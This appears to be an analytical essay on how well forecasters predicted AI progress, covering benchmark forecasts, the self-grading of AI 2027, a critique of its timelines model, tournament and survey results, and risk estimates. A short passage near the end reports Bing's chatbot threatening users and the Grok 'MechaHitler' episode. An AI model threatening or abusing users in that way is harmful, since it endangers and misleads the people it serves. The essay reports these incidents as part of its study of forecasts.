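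If these forecasters learned something real from working on AI full-time, their predictions about it should have become more accurate. A forecaster who had just adopted colleagues' opinions would improve only if those opinions happened to be right.

### The miss on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts, through the platform Hypermind, of AI's scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. Lifland later admitted that his own forecast for MATH was badly wrong. Another test was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

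| Test | Crowd's forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The crowd had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, so AI made almost four years of expected progress in less than one. Lifland did no better, saying that even with a more flexible interface than Hypermind's, he would very likely have given such a high score less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, and the group thought there was roughly a 75% chance that AI would still score below 50.3% in 2026.

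The timing makes the miss look a little worse than it was. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters hadn't expected a jump of that size for years, so they were wrong about how AI was improving either way.

In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once interest in language models surged after GPT-3. He had also paid too little attention to how quickly AI usually masters new language tests. AI had beaten human performance on one of them, SuperGLUE, within about a year and a half.

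He then shortened his AGI timeline and moved his median forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He thought the shorter timelines should raise his probability of AI doom by 2100 "a bit", and guessed he would end up between 20% and 60%.

Lifland's revision is more clearly a response to evidence than any other change on record. He had written down a forecast in advance, a public result contradicted it, and he could say which assumptions had failed. Anyone with the same forecast would have had reason to revise it, regardless of their social circle. He also avoided overcorrecting. When a reader suggested that forecasters' errors were all underestimates of AI progress, he replied that an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated it.

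Lifland's revision was still too small, since AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, eight years before his new median. He had warned that he didn't know how to turn a surprising test score into a new date for AGI, and he called his method "very brittle". The MATH result was even weaker evidence about danger, because it affected his risk estimate only by making powerful AI seem closer.

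Steinhardt's own record suggests that feedback can help. In 2021 he found even the crowd's MATH forecasts surprisingly aggressive. A year later he registered his own predictions for mid-2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both near the middle of his range. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated progress on MMLU. Two questions are too few to establish skill, but Steinhardt had also published his reasoning beforehand, and most of the sources of progress he listed for MATH turned out to matter.

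### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the most detailed predictions Lifland has published since he began forecasting AI full time. On AXRP, he said the team had tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop. A fair grade should therefore depend mostly on the main points.

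The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, across the scenario's predictions for 2025, overall AI progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At 50%, AI would take 20 months to reach a level that it reaches in ten months in the scenario.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
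| Leading AI company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the team averaged the predictions. It grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and the team didn't want those to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions made the forecasts look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

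Most of the descriptions held up too. *AI 2027* correctly described AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but often bungled tasks, while specialized coding agents began to change programmers' work. Other correct predictions were easy. The team admitted that companies were already training AI to follow a written specification, as the scenario described, when it came out.

The scenario also overstated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before METR, a group that measures AI's abilities, released an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of the speedup had only reached the level the scenario assumed for its start.

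In August 2026 the team raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Some of that rise may have come from no longer grading older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow. The scenario was very close on early 2026, when AI automates much of coding, but less accurate on mid-2026. China had not merged its AI companies' projects or rushed to acquire computing power, as far as the team could tell, and the leading US companies were not yet secure against the best criminal hackers.

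The scenario's biggest miss was public attention. It predicted a sharp rise in the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, but the survey showed none. The team wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A reader objected that this was the impression of people already interested in AI, and the team agreed that others should trust the survey over the team's impressions unless they had evidence of their own. The team had also suggested that public attention perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace of progress, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it. Leaving it out is sensible for predicting dates, but doing so after the prediction failed makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

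Small differences in the pace change the predicted dates. Kokotajlo calculated in April 2026 that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if the pace stayed at 65%. The August update put its arrival in mid-2027 with the pace at 75%. The team doesn't seem to have published a newer grading.

The scenario was faster than Lifland's own forecast, so a pace below 100% isn't really a miss for him. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. His median for that milestone was 2030, about 60 months after publication, or an average of roughly 40% of the scenario's pace. So far AI has moved faster than that, although he expected some of the obstacles to come later.

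The main weakness of this grading is that the authors scored their own predictions. They also didn't compare those predictions with a simple rule, such as extending every trend in a straight line, so the pace doesn't show whether their expertise improved the predictions.

### What titotal got right about the model

The scenario came with a mathematical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of it. One version of the model started from METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take humans. It set that length at 15 minutes for early 2025 and extended the trend until AI could do the work of a top programmer.

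The authors gave about 40–45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the task length is infinite, whatever it was at the start. When one reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 2026 was still the simulation's most common year for a superhuman coder, though the median moved to 2035. titotal argued that the authors had given little reason to choose this curve over others that fit the data equally well. As examples, titotal drew six curves with plausible stories behind them, in which the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from less than a year later to never.

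titotal also found discrepancies between the model and how the authors presented it. A graph that they had shared widely did not come from the model. Another part of the write-up fitted a curve to scores on the research test RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than one of its own forecasters believed.

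The authors paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. They first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but later edited the comment to say that a significant change was plausible. The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), attributed the bad results for past years largely to a bug. Fixing it moved the median by about nine months. Together with fixes for problems that Peter Johnson had found and some smaller changes, this moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

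Those corrections nearly doubled the model's predicted wait, from 28 months after publication to 55. A model that sensitive to errors shouldn't be trusted much on its own. Lifland relied on it more than on any other model, but he had set his own median later, at 2030, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought this later date looked more accurate than the model's original output. In this case, the general forecasting habit of allowing for undiscovered errors helped him more than the technical work did.

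The authors still defend the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite task length, which progress can reach in finite time only if the doublings speed up. They also think planning and correcting mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, so an AI that learns those skills for one long task can use them on even longer ones. These are reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't determine when it starts or how strong it is.

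The authors think a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming it is far away. titotal prefers plans that work under many assumptions. The authors agree, but think those assumptions should include the possibility that AGI comes soon.

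The grading from early 2026 partly supports both sides. The AI Futures Project found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace on the graph that titotal had criticized, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the actual model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. So the graph had made the team's forecast look worse than it was. But titotal's six curves differ mainly in later years, so a good match over a few months can't show which is right.

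### How outsiders did on the same kind of question

The best comparison with people who didn't move is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters and experts to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

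| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Language models improved quickly at all these skills together, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence, which favors the experts as forecasters of AI by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the results were independent.

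Some of the experts' advantage came just from knowing recent news. Steinhardt noted that in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed the paper that just raised the record to 50%. People who work in AI hear about such papers quickly, so a forecaster who moves into the field should gain that advantage at once, before developing deeper expertise.

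Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other subjects, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, and they were right only about AI. Joining a field may make forecasters generally more optimistic about its technology, and that optimism looks like skill when the technology happens to advance quickly.

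The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The accuracy scores combined AI with climate, weapons and other subjects, so there could still be a link between concern and accuracy on AI alone.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

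### The yearly surveys

Since the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, has run surveys that score people's AI forecasts for the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the first survey, which had 421 participants.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts | 1.1 | 1.13 |
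| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were far better than the ones for MATH in 2022, though some were too high and others too low. The combined median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly through luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record on that test from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement guessed much too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high.

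Wildeford's 14th place put him in the top 4% of participants. It is the only public result on AI questions for a forecaster who clearly meets this report's criteria and had already moved into full-time AI forecasting. It is a good result, but he was also a top general forecaster before he worked on AI, and without an earlier score on AI questions, we can't tell how much the job improved his forecasts.

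Lifland's result isn't public. He stayed anonymous because he had helped choose the scoring method and decide how questions resolved, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. His most recent public ranking on AI questions is therefore from 2022, when he came 70th out of 146. Of his colleagues who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo had answered before o3, and he came 8th among the 138 people who did so. Those are strong results for one small organization, though staff who did badly could have chosen not to share their names.

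In their worst answers, the staff overestimated AI progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and Kokotajlo and Larsen on RE-Bench. They predicted public attention better than most people did, though that was what *AI 2027* got most wrong.

In Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, participants who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly lower than those who expected this later, but the difference could easily be chance. Most participants came from AI Digest's own audience, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Worried people can evidently forecast test scores well, but the survey had few unworried participants to compare them with.

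The 2026 survey can't be fully scored until the year ends, but early signs suggest that some informed forecasters were too cautious again. The AI blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reported that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also raised its forecast of AI's importance in 2040 between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, but that forecast can't be scored yet.

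### From test scores to catastrophe

Good forecasts of AI's abilities support only one part of a catastrophe estimate. Carlsmith's report divides the risk into six steps, and the first three cover building dangerous AI. If events proved those three certain, Good Judgment's superforecasters would put the risk at 0.5% and Lifland would put it at 68%, given their figures for the last three steps. They would agree about what AI can do and how hard it is to make safe, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 100.

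Repeatedly underestimating AI could still be a reason to distrust a low risk estimate. Someone who underestimates how well AI will do on tests may also underestimate how well it would do in a conflict with humans, which matters for the later steps. In a small example from the 2025 survey, the median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. But the danger there is people misusing AI to help with weapons, which doesn't show that an AI would try to take power.

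The resolved questions contain very little about alignment. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025, AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users. Its authors list one possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok, but users had partly provoked it. Nobody can judge from one doubtful case whether a much more capable AI would be safe.

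*AI 2027* did worst at predicting how people would respond to AI, and its clearest misses concerned the American public and the Chinese government. Correcting these misses doesn't clearly raise or lower the risk. The public has paid less attention than predicted, which puts less pressure on companies to be careful, but China hasn't joined an all-out race, which leaves more room to slow down.
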